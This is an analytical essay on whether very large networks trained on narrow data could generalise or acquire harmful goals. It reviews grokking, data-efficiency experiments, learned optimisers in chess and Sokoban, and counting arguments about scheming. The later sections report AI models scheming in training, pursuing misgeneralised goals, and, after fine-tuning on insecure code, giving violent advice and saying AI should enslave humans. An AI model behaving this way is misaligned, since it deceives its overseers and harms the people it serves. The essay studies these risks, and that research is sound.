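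A high learning rate makes the steps too large for the network to stay in a narrow minimum of the loss, so it jumps out, which is why he calls the process catapulting. The learning rate then falls to let the network settle somewhere new, before rising again, and the cycle repeats many times. Memorised facts depend on precise weights, which the large steps keep disturbing. A general algorithm should work over a wider range of weights and should therefore survive them.

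Gwern would also filter the training text heavily for quality, remove repetition, and fill each batch with examples that are as different from one another as possible, so that every step has to improve many skills at once. He expects the results to look poor for most of the training run, until many abilities improve together.

The evidence on learning rates is mixed. Higher rates delayed memorisation in Marion and Wu's image generators, as Gwern would expect, but the highest rate led to memorisation in Tian's arithmetic experiments. Nanda and colleagues' network also learned the rule gradually, so it didn't have to jump to a distant region first.

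### The evidence from people

Much of Gwern's case comes from comparing networks with brains. By an extremely loose estimate, a human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, several hundred times as many as GPT-3. Yet people remember very little of what they read and forget most of their childhood. A language model can memorise a page after training on it once, but it makes mistakes that no similarly knowledgeable person would make. Gwern thinks people forget so much and generalise better for the same reason.

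Gwern also points to people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek memorised books as a toddler but could not explain many common proverbs. Solomon Shereshevsky, a mnemonist studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria, remembered exactly how a face had looked but struggled to recognise it when it looked different. Gwern thinks such people resemble language models. He also compares the sudden spurts and strange errors of childhood to the spikes in a network's loss whenever its learning rate rises.

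Another explanation for how people learn from so little text is that they also take in an enormous amount through their senses. Gwern replies that most of this input is predictable, and that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A further explanation is that children choose what to learn. Gwern doubts that they choose well, since they'll watch the same video hundreds of times.

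These replies weaken the rival explanations without ruling them out. A blind child still hears, touches and moves around, so losing one sense isn't the same as learning from text alone. Many savants have neurological damage, which could harm abstract thinking directly. Brains and networks differ in so many ways that we can't attribute the gap to size and learning rate without an experiment. Childhood also isn't a narrow dataset, so the comparison at most suggests that a large network could learn a lot from a small but varied dataset.

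### How to test it

Gwern suggests starting with arithmetic, because problems are easy to generate and language models still often solve them by unreliable rules of thumb. Researchers would train some networks by catapulting and others by the standard method, then compare them on only the hardest 0.1% of problems, because on ordinary problems the standard networks' memorised answers might hide any advantage from catapulting.

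Researchers would compare how quickly errors fall with scale. Suppose errors fall in proportion to C^(−0.1) under the standard method, where C is compute, and C^(−0.2) under the new one. Ten times the compute then cuts errors by 21% under the standard method and 37% under the new one. If the new method starts with three times as many errors, it catches up only after compute has grown by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. An early test therefore has to measure how quickly errors fall as compute grows, because the better method could still be making more errors at that stage. Researchers could also look inside the network to check whether it had learned true arithmetic.

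For images, he proposes using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Because standard accuracy is already so high, he would test on datasets designed to make classifiers fail, or measure resistance to adversarial examples. He predicts that even a small CIFAR-10 network might become both accurate and robust if it trained for long enough on an unusual learning-rate schedule. Few other theories predict this, so a success would be informative, and some versions of the experiment would need only one GPU.

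A positive result would be good evidence that the usual training method, rather than CIFAR-10 itself, causes many fragile shortcuts. A negative result would be much harder to interpret. Gwern warns that bugs, poor settings or too little training time could make a run appear to fail, but any negative result could be explained away like this. The proposal needs a prediction of how large the network must be, and how long it must train, before failure counts against the idea.

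### The argument without brains

In August 2026 the blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, restated the argument without relying on the human brain's development. He argued that language models generalise worse than people because they haven't grokked subjects such as language. In his account, grokking requires training a very large network for a long time on a fairly small dataset. Leading laboratories don't do this, and he argued that one of them should try it.

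The weak point in this argument is the assumption that language has deep rules to grok, as modular addition does. Goedecke considers this an open question, but he thinks language probably does have such rules, because its structure reflects how the world and human minds work. Even if he is right, that structure might consist of many separate regularities that a network learns one at a time, with no sudden improvement.

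Goedecke also discusses an argument, made in one paper, that language models already grok. The models' benchmark scores rose slightly, dropped, and then rose a lot, while the amount they had memorised increased smoothly. He thinks this shows how hard it is to tell grokking from ordinary generalisation. If so, the claim that models don't grok means only that a further large improvement is possible. His evidence for that is still that humans generalise better.

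Cost may explain why nobody has tried. Goedecke imagines a run in which training loss soon reaches zero, but performance on new text doesn't improve for weeks or months. We can roughly check this timescale. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass of 100 million tokens through 100 trillion parameters takes 6 × 10²² operations. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, running at the speed he assumes, would finish one pass in about half an hour and a thousand passes in about three weeks. A real run would probably be slower, because the steps have to happen in sequence and engineers may not yet know how to train a network that large.

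Goedecke notes some evidence against the idea. BabyLM has been running for four years without producing a leap in generalisation, and an experiment that trained a nine-billion-parameter model on limited data didn't produce one either. He expects Gwern to reply that those networks were far too small, and he is unsure whether Gwern is right.

### How far can repeated text go?

Less ambitious experiments have measured what extra compute can get out of a fixed amount of text. The earlier view came from Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023. As *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises their result, up to four passes over the same data are almost as good as fresh data, after which the gains diminish rapidly. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula behind it:

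effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to experiments. If R* were 15, four passes in total would be worth 3.7U fresh tokens, and 16 passes would be worth 10.5U. More passes could never raise the total above 16U.

Under this formula, more repetition never hurts. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that it does. Their simplest correction adds a penalty to the loss:

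penalty = P × R × N / U

N is the number of parameters and P is another fitted constant. The penalty is larger for bigger networks and smaller datasets, and in more detailed versions each extra pass does more damage than the last. With 500 million unique tokens, a rule that did not account for overfitting gave 390 million parameters and eight passes. For twice the compute, it gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, and perplexity worsened from 19.0 to 20.4. With the same doubled compute, a model with 2.2 billion parameters and only three passes reached 17.7.

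This seems to suggest that an enormous network would do poorly on a tiny dataset, but P depends on the training method. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. This supports Gwern's broader claim that much of the overfitting comes from the training method.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked almost exactly the thought experiment's question, but about text. They fixed the dataset at 200 million tokens and looked for the best model that any amount of compute could produce. With the standard method, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. After they increased weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual value and retuned the other settings, larger models did better again. The loss followed this curve, with N in billions of parameters:

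loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

The first term is already very small at 1.4 billion parameters. The formula gives a loss of 3.47 at that size, and an infinitely large network would lower it by only about 0.04.

Combining several networks worked better than enlarging one. Kim and colleagues trained separate models on the same text, starting from different random weights, and averaged their logits. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each network learns only some of the useful features in the data, and different networks learn different ones. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model.

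They also used a trained model of 300 million parameters to generate text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The second model did better than the first, although all the information in the generated text came from the original 200 million tokens. The first training run must therefore have left some useful structure in those tokens unlearned.

### Ten times the data efficiency

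The research group Q Labs runs the NanoGPT Slowrun challenge, which gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

Three months later, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, described a way to build an ensemble with less compute. The learning rate rises and falls every two passes through the data, and they save a copy of the network each time the rate is at its lowest. After the first few copies, each new one also learns from the previous one's predictions. They then use a small set of text held out from training to decide how much weight each copy's prediction gets. They compare this to Solomonoff induction, though their method averages at most a few hundred similar networks.

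A data-efficiency factor is how many times more text the team's standard model would need to reach the same loss. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens and Mandal and colleagues used 100 million. Their standard models differed, so factors can be compared only within each team's results.

| Method | Unique tokens | Data-efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 200 million | 2.09 |
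| One infinitely large model (extrapolated) | 200 million | 2.29 |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million | 3.75 |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 200 million | 5.17 |
| Eight models of 1.8 billion parameters, 256 passes in total | 100 million | About 10 |
| 128 saved copies from two runs, 256 passes in total | 100 million | About 12 |
| 480 saved copies from five runs, 960 passes in total | 100 million | About 12.9 |

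The last two rows show the gains levelling off. Nearly four times as much training lowered the loss only from 3.003 to 2.987. Beyond three parallel runs, adding another made a difference of around 0.001. When a single run went on too long, its later copies got worse.

A factor of 12.9 makes 100 million tokens as useful as about 1.3 billion, but a trillion is still nearly 800 times more. Average accuracy across three simple tests of science and everyday physical knowledge rose modestly, from 64.4% for the eight-model ensemble to 66.0% for the largest one. Kim and colleagues report a factor of 17.5 for further training in mathematics, but they started with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Reducing the batch size alone accounted for a large part of the improvement, so the original settings were a weak baseline.

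Gwern cites both Kim and colleagues and Slowrun as consistent with his proposal. Mandal and colleagues' method shares several ingredients with the proposal, including an oversized network, strong regularisation, a small dataset and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. The method produced steady improvement and no sudden leap. But their network had 18 parameters per token, not a million per word, and a curve fitted to gradual progress can't rule out a jump at a much larger scale. The measured limits fit the earlier estimate that a fixed dataset contains a fixed amount of structure that today's kind of learner can find.

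### Solving a puzzle from a few examples

Some very small networks have solved reasoning puzzles with almost no data. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a different hidden rule and shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which that rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall.

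*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) introduced CompressARC, which trains a new network of 76,000 parameters on each puzzle. Each network starts with random weights and trains on no other puzzle. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each.

CompressARC uses description length directly as its training loss. The network turns a block of random numbers into a complete puzzle, including the missing answer, and training adjusts both the weights and the distribution of the random numbers to minimise:

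loss = bits to specify the input + bits to correct the known grids

The loss doesn't include the missing grid. If the network finds a compact way to produce all the known grids, the same process usually has to fill in the missing one too, and the network gives that grid as its answer. Spelling out each known grid separately would take more bits and give no useful answer. The formula leaves out the length of the weights, so it only approximates the full description length.

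The network's design supplies a lot of knowledge about the puzzles. Liao and Gu built it so that rotating or reflecting the grids, swapping colours, or reordering the examples changes the output in the same way. They also gave it operations for shifting patterns by one pixel, summing rows or columns, and carrying a value across the grid. They used the benchmark's training puzzles to help choose these features. When they trained a standard image network under the same restriction, it solved 0.75% of the puzzles.

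The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that it starts with a draft answer and a set of internal notes, revises the notes several times, and then uses them to revise the answer. It can repeat this process up to 16 times. This loop is the main thing its design adds, and it lets the small network carry out a longer chain of reasoning than its few layers could in a single pass.

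The scores below come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version from 2025.

| System | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image network | The target puzzle | 0.75% | Not reported |
| CompressARC | The target puzzle | 20% | 4% |
| Brute-force search for rules | None | 40% | Not reported |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC puzzles, no pretraining | 45% | 8% |
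| System based on a large language model, 2024 | Internet-scale text | 87.5% | Not reported |

These results show that such puzzles don't require enormous training data. But the search program scored 40% without any training, which suggests that a good set of built-in operations can solve many of them. Scores also fell sharply on ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% on it, and its developers relied heavily on synthetic data.

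### Small and narrow together

The text experiments used small but varied data, and the ARC-AGI puzzles each have their own rule. CompressARC comes closest to learning from data that is both small and narrow, because each of its networks trains on a few grids with one rule. When training succeeds, the network can solve that puzzle, but CompressARC starts the next one with new random weights. The ability to handle many kinds of puzzle comes from the architecture and training procedure, which Liao and Gu designed.

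The same methods might well improve a CIFAR-10 classifier. Averaging the predictions of several networks could combine the different clues they had learned about frogs and ships, but every clue would still be about the ten classes. Gwern wants the training text to be as diverse as possible because he thinks the data determines whether a network learns how to learn. For CIFAR-10, he predicts only a more human-like and robust classifier.

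Catapulting might even make general intelligence less likely to emerge from training on CIFAR-10, because it favours solutions that keep working when the weights move a long way. The large steps would damage any machinery for planning or proving theorems, and the gradient would repair it only if that helped the network label images.

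## Would scaling the optimiser on a narrow task produce dangerous goals?

A network trained on CIFAR-10 could be a concern without becoming generally intelligent if a powerful enough optimiser gave it harmful goals. To cause harm in pursuit of a goal, the network would need a process that searches for ways to achieve an objective, an objective that extends beyond labelling pictures, knowledge of the wider world, and a way to act on it. SGD would be expected to produce any of these only if it lowered the loss or was a side effect of something that did.

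### When search beats stored answers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. SGD is an optimiser because it searches through weight settings for ones with a low loss. The network it produces usually isn't an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching, and Hubinger and colleagues think the same is generally true of image classifiers. SGD could also produce a network that runs its own search, which they call a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

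Whether this happens should depend partly on how varied the task is. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total. It can spend them on stored heuristics, which are ready-made rules for what to do, or on building a search process that supplies x bits of its own in every situation. Building that process costs f(x) bits. If the task contains N situations that each need a completely different response, the heuristics have to share what is left, so the total for each situation is:

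(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, let P be 10,000 bits and f(x) be x², so that powerful searches are disproportionately hard to build. The best division is then:

| Distinct situations, N | Bits from search, x | Bits from stored heuristics, per situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

As N grows, each situation gets a smaller share of the heuristics, but the search applies in full to every situation. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and concede that N is vague, since a task can be varied in one respect and uniform in another.

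CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but its N is far smaller, because one set of features identifies most frogs. Searching through its ten possible labels would also contribute very little, at most 3.32 bits. Chess is far more varied, because a move that wins in one position can lose in another that looks almost the same.

### Short programs and fast programs

Searching for a solution can also take a shorter program than storing one when the training data has no variety. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training on a single long and complicated maze. Suppose the route to the exit passes 10,000 junctions, with two choices at each. Storing the route takes 10,000 bits, but a program that explores any maze until it finds the exit might take only 2,000. If training favours short programs, it could produce a system that solves every maze after training on one.

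Very narrow data could lead to a general method here because a route through a maze is hard to find but easy to check. A few lines of code can test whether the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. CIFAR-10 lacks this property, since nobody can write a similarly short test for whether a picture shows a frog. A program that searched for the right label would have to contain such a test, and the test would already be a classifier.

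Even for the maze, the result depends on whether training also favours fast programs. Following the stored route takes 10,000 steps, while the search might need a million if the maze has a million junctions.

| Program | Length (bits) | Steps | Cost if only length counts | Cost if each step adds 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Search | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |

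The stored route takes little computation to run because it was worked out during training, whereas the search has to find a route each time it runs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on running time to disfavour learned optimisers, although they expect a penalty on program length to favour them. They also conjecture, speculatively, that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem is never a learned optimiser. Every operation in such a circuit needs its own gate, so a longer computation needs a bigger circuit.

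Neural networks face both pressures, because simplicity bias and weight decay favour compact solutions while a fixed number of layers limits the running time. A recurrent network can compute for longer because it runs repeatedly and keeps information between steps. A larger network can also represent more algorithms, which Hubinger and colleagues think makes a learned optimiser more likely, provided that training rewards having one. But a partly formed search algorithm may not lower the loss at all.

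### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess seems to satisfy these conditions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero considers future moves. They removed the search that programmers had written and kept only the network that suggests moves. This network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and picks a move in a single pass. Even without the search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

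They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They discarded the ones that the main network got wrong and the ones that a smaller, weaker version could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough to solve those. This left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Unless White foresees the rook move, the knight move appears to lose a piece for nothing.

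The network keeps a separate list of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test where it stored information about later moves. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the main network's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran the main network on the original board, replacing the values for one square with those from the altered board. If the network became much less likely to choose the winning move, that square's original values had held information the network used to find it.

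The square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing its values in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the winning move from 50% to 13%. The next most important square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, where the network needs it to choose a move. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, was enough to cut a 50% chance of choosing the right move to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from using the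 third move's square, which should hide what that move would achieve, the effect was at least this large in 60% of the puzzles tested. A simple probe trained to read the network's internal values predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network uses look-ahead on hard puzzles, because interfering with the future moves changed its choice. It is weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. The effects were also weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares, so some of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence that Leela's network considers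 several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails or still works but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override it.

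The network's training also favoured look-ahead in an unusual way, because SGD trained it to predict the results of searches run by an earlier version of the engine. The built-in search may therefore have increased the benefit of learning to search, whereas Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building search into a system might reduce it.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. Researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI studied recurrent networks that learned the game through model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good play without giving the network a model of the game to plan with.

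Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance and influences them. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level. During those steps the network sometimes moves in cycles, which gives it extra computation, and they showed that training rewards this. These findings fit the prediction that networks are more likely to learn search when they can store intermediate results and keep working on them.

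*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers how such a network plans. Parts of the network's memory each correspond to a direction, and a high value at one location means that a box there will get pushed in that direction. Learned filters extend chains of pushes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, while obstacles receive negative values. The filters encode how each action changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game without being given one.

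Narrow training can therefore produce something very close to a learned optimiser. The 2024 study extended its network to puzzles much larger than those in training, but they were still Sokoban puzzles, and the plans were about moving boxes to marked squares. Likewise, the future moves represented in Leela's network are all chess moves.

### What would the objective be about?

A learned optimiser's objective can differ from the training objective, as long as it leads to good results on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and only a maze with a blue door would reveal the difference.

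Something similar happened in CoinRun, a game where the agent has to reach a coin at the far right of each level. According to a commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), Langosco and colleagues found that an agent had learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem.

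The agent learned the wrong goal, but it was as narrow as the intended one. Both goals concern positions on a CoinRun level, and the agent's inputs show only these levels. The closest equivalent for CIFAR-10 is a classifier that identifies ships by blue water, which is still an error about pictures.

Training a network to label pictures would not reinforce the extra machinery needed to pursue a goal outside the task. A network could in principle label pictures correctly as a means to such a goal, but its labels would be no better than an ordinary classifier's.

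A system with an explicit objective also won't necessarily pursue it by every available means. Belrose and Pope imagine hospital software that generates many plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. They expect that generating more plans would eventually produce one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the room constantly and never operating, but not one that blackmails the hospital into cancelling surgery, because such a plan wouldn't resemble anything the classifier had learned to rate as safe.

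This is a good reason to doubt that more optimisation automatically produces wider goals, though a hospital that never operates would still harm its patients. The example also depends on the classifier, since an objective learned from much broader experience could give high scores to other kinds of plans.

### Knowledge of the world and a way to act

A network could label pictures well for an ulterior purpose only if it had learned that it was in training, that its answers affected what happened to it, and that circumstances would later change. CIFAR-10 contains only pictures of animals and vehicles, each labelled with one of ten classes. A network trained to predict the pixels would learn much more than one trained to predict the labels, but it would not need to learn anything about computers or laboratories. An ideal reasoner with the universal prior might consider hypotheses about whoever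 made the data, but SGD has no comparable way to reach them.

Training on text is different because it involves predicting people, which Hubinger and colleagues point out may require reasoning about goals and plans. They also point out that a network could reuse this reasoning to pursue goals itself. People labelled the images in CIFAR-10 too, but a network can recognise a frog without modelling the person who labelled it.

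A classifier also has almost no way to act. It outputs ten numbers, and in ordinary training those numbers don't affect which image comes next. The gradient for each image depends on the answer for that image, so SGD never rewards a wrong answer now for a later benefit. Reinforcement learning does reward this kind of sacrifice, as when a chess program gives up a knight to win the game, but that program's reward depends only on what happens on the board.

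If someone connected a trained classifier to a machine, its mistakes might be dangerous. People would have created that danger by giving the classifier a job it couldn't do reliably.

### Do counting arguments predict harmful goals?

One argument for expecting dangerous goals doesn't depend on the task. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith calls it the strict counting argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve nearly all of them. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

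Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more convincing. In this version, training could seemingly produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason why training would not produce one.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will always overfit, meaning that they fit the training data but fail on new examples. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems is:

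19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

A function chosen at random from these would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. Counting functions therefore predicts that networks won't generalise on this task, but they do. It also predicts that wider networks, which can represent more functions, will do worse, but they usually do better.

Networks can represent bad solutions, so an inability to represent them can't explain this either. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a loss term that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test set. Many had weights close to those of a network that ordinary SGD had found, which scored 98.5%.

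Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

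| What we choose at random | Probability that the line is longer |
|---|---|
| The line's two endpoints | 1/3 |
| The line's distance from the centre, along a radius | 1/2 |
| The line's midpoint, anywhere inside the circle | 1/4 |

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He thinks a valid argument has to be based on counting programs or weight settings, because many more of these implement a simple function than a complicated one.

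Suppose every program has one million bits. A lookup table for CIFAR-10's training labels uses 166,000 of them, and the other 834,000 can take any value without affecting the answers. If a classifier and its corrections need only 45,300 bits, the length of the best message described earlier, then 954,700 bits are free. That gives 2^834,000 versions of the lookup table and 2^954,700 versions of the classifier, so a program chosen at random from these is 2^120,700 times more likely to be the classifier than the lookup table. This count predicts generalisation for the same reason that simple solutions fill more of the space of weights.

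Byrnes made a related point in a later discussion of the essay, where he called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". Specifying that a system has some goal takes fewer bits than specifying that its goal is helpfulness. The remaining bits can specify any of a huge number of goals, most of which aren't helpfulness.

Another participant asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the probabilities. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. A defender of the argument replied that under any reasonable weighting, most goals still differ from human values. The first participant answered that this reasoning would also rule out successful uses of deep learning, such as language models that can follow instructions in other languages after instruction training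 in English.

Simplicity is also hard to define. Carlsmith considers discussions of it "often problematically vague". Belrose and Pope add that if a simple goal is just one with a short description in an efficient language, then "simple" means "likely", and our intuitions about which goals are simple are of little use in predicting what SGD will find.

So the replies successfully defend counting as a method, but they don't establish that scheming is likely. To do that, someone would have to estimate how much of a real network's weight space leads to each kind of goal, and how SGD moves through that space. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes the reasonable middle position that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how training really works. In the comments, its author notes that hardly any of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent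 as a mouse would produce legs, yet natural selection has produced legs many times.

Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is improbable. They also give some independent reasons to think it unlikely, including that modern networks resemble collections of shallower networks. Such networks would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. But the look-ahead in Leela's network shows that SGD can produce at least some reasoning of this kind when a task rewards it.

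### Does memorisation support either side?

Networks sometimes memorise, so Belrose and Pope's claim that they almost always learn patterns that generalise is too broad. Cases of memorisation might seem to show that the counting argument was right.

Modular addition shows why this doesn't follow. Nanda and colleagues' networks learned the rule for addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table, even though 113^8,939 functions fit that much data and only one of them is addition. A count that weights every function equally would predict memorisation at that share, and at almost any share short of the whole table. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, the rule became the more efficient solution at roughly 12% to 16%. These results fit a count weighted by simplicity much better than an equal count, but they concern ways of doing arithmetic and don't measure how common different goals are.

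Memorisation is also a different failure from scheming, which would require a model to remain highly capable in new situations and use that capability for the wrong purpose. A model that has only memorised its training data has no useful answer for a new equation. If memorisation wins on a small dataset, that is a reason to expect an incompetent system, but it is no reassurance about systems trained on data too varied to memorise.

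### Does high capability imply goals?

Some AI safety researchers argue that sufficiently capable systems must be goal-directed to some degree, however they were trained. A system that can carry out difficult research, for example, has to deal with obstacles nobody anticipated, and to do this reliably it must choose actions based on the results it expects. Byrnes makes a similar point about scheming. Long-term planning and deception are complicated, so we shouldn't expect them in a randomly chosen network, but anyone asking about a powerful general AI has already assumed that training produced such abilities.

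A system that can pursue goals need not have one fixed goal in every context. It might plan skilfully towards whatever its current instructions require and have no aim that lasts beyond them. Those who expect fixed goals reply that inconsistent goals interfere with each other, so a capable system would tend to remove the inconsistencies. We don't know how strong this tendency would be, and evidence about it has to come from systems with broad abilities.

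The argument doesn't apply to a CIFAR-10 classifier, because high capability here means the ability to bring about results in unfamiliar circumstances. Raising a classifier's accuracy from 93% to 99.9% makes it better at naming objects, a task with no obstacles to overcome or actions to choose between. A chess network does choose actions for their results, but it can become far better than any person at chess without benefiting from any plan that isn't a sequence of chess moves.

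## What does narrow training do to a model that is already general?

A network that starts with random weights has to get all its abilities from its training data, architecture and training procedure. Developers often start instead with a language model that has already trained on a huge variety of text, and train it further on a narrow dataset. This is called fine-tuning.

A small fine-tuning dataset can have a large effect because it only has to select among things the model can already do. Suppose a model can give either careful or harmful answers, and initially assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to harmful answers being wanted. Suppose each training example is four times as likely if harmful answers are wanted as if careful ones are. An ideal learner would then judge the two possibilities about equally likely after five examples, and the harmful one about 1,000 times as likely as the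 other after ten. SGD needs more examples, but it also only has to select between existing abilities. A network with random weights can't give either kind of answer, and ten examples wouldn't teach it to.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security vulnerabilities. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, including some violent advice, to about 20% of a set of questions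 unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for views on philosophy, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning models on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on code therefore wasn't enough to cause the change, even when the code was insecure, if the examples gave an innocent reason for it.

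The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaved on a typical question. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model can write insecure code without being hostile to people, but GPT-4o didn't learn only to write bad code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

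Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't prevent broad misalignment, even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Misaligned answers to general questions disappeared only when the bad advice was diluted one to 12. At that ratio, the model had hardly learned the narrow task either, giving bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They eventually produced a model that was bad only at medicine by penalising changes in its behaviour elsewhere:

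loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

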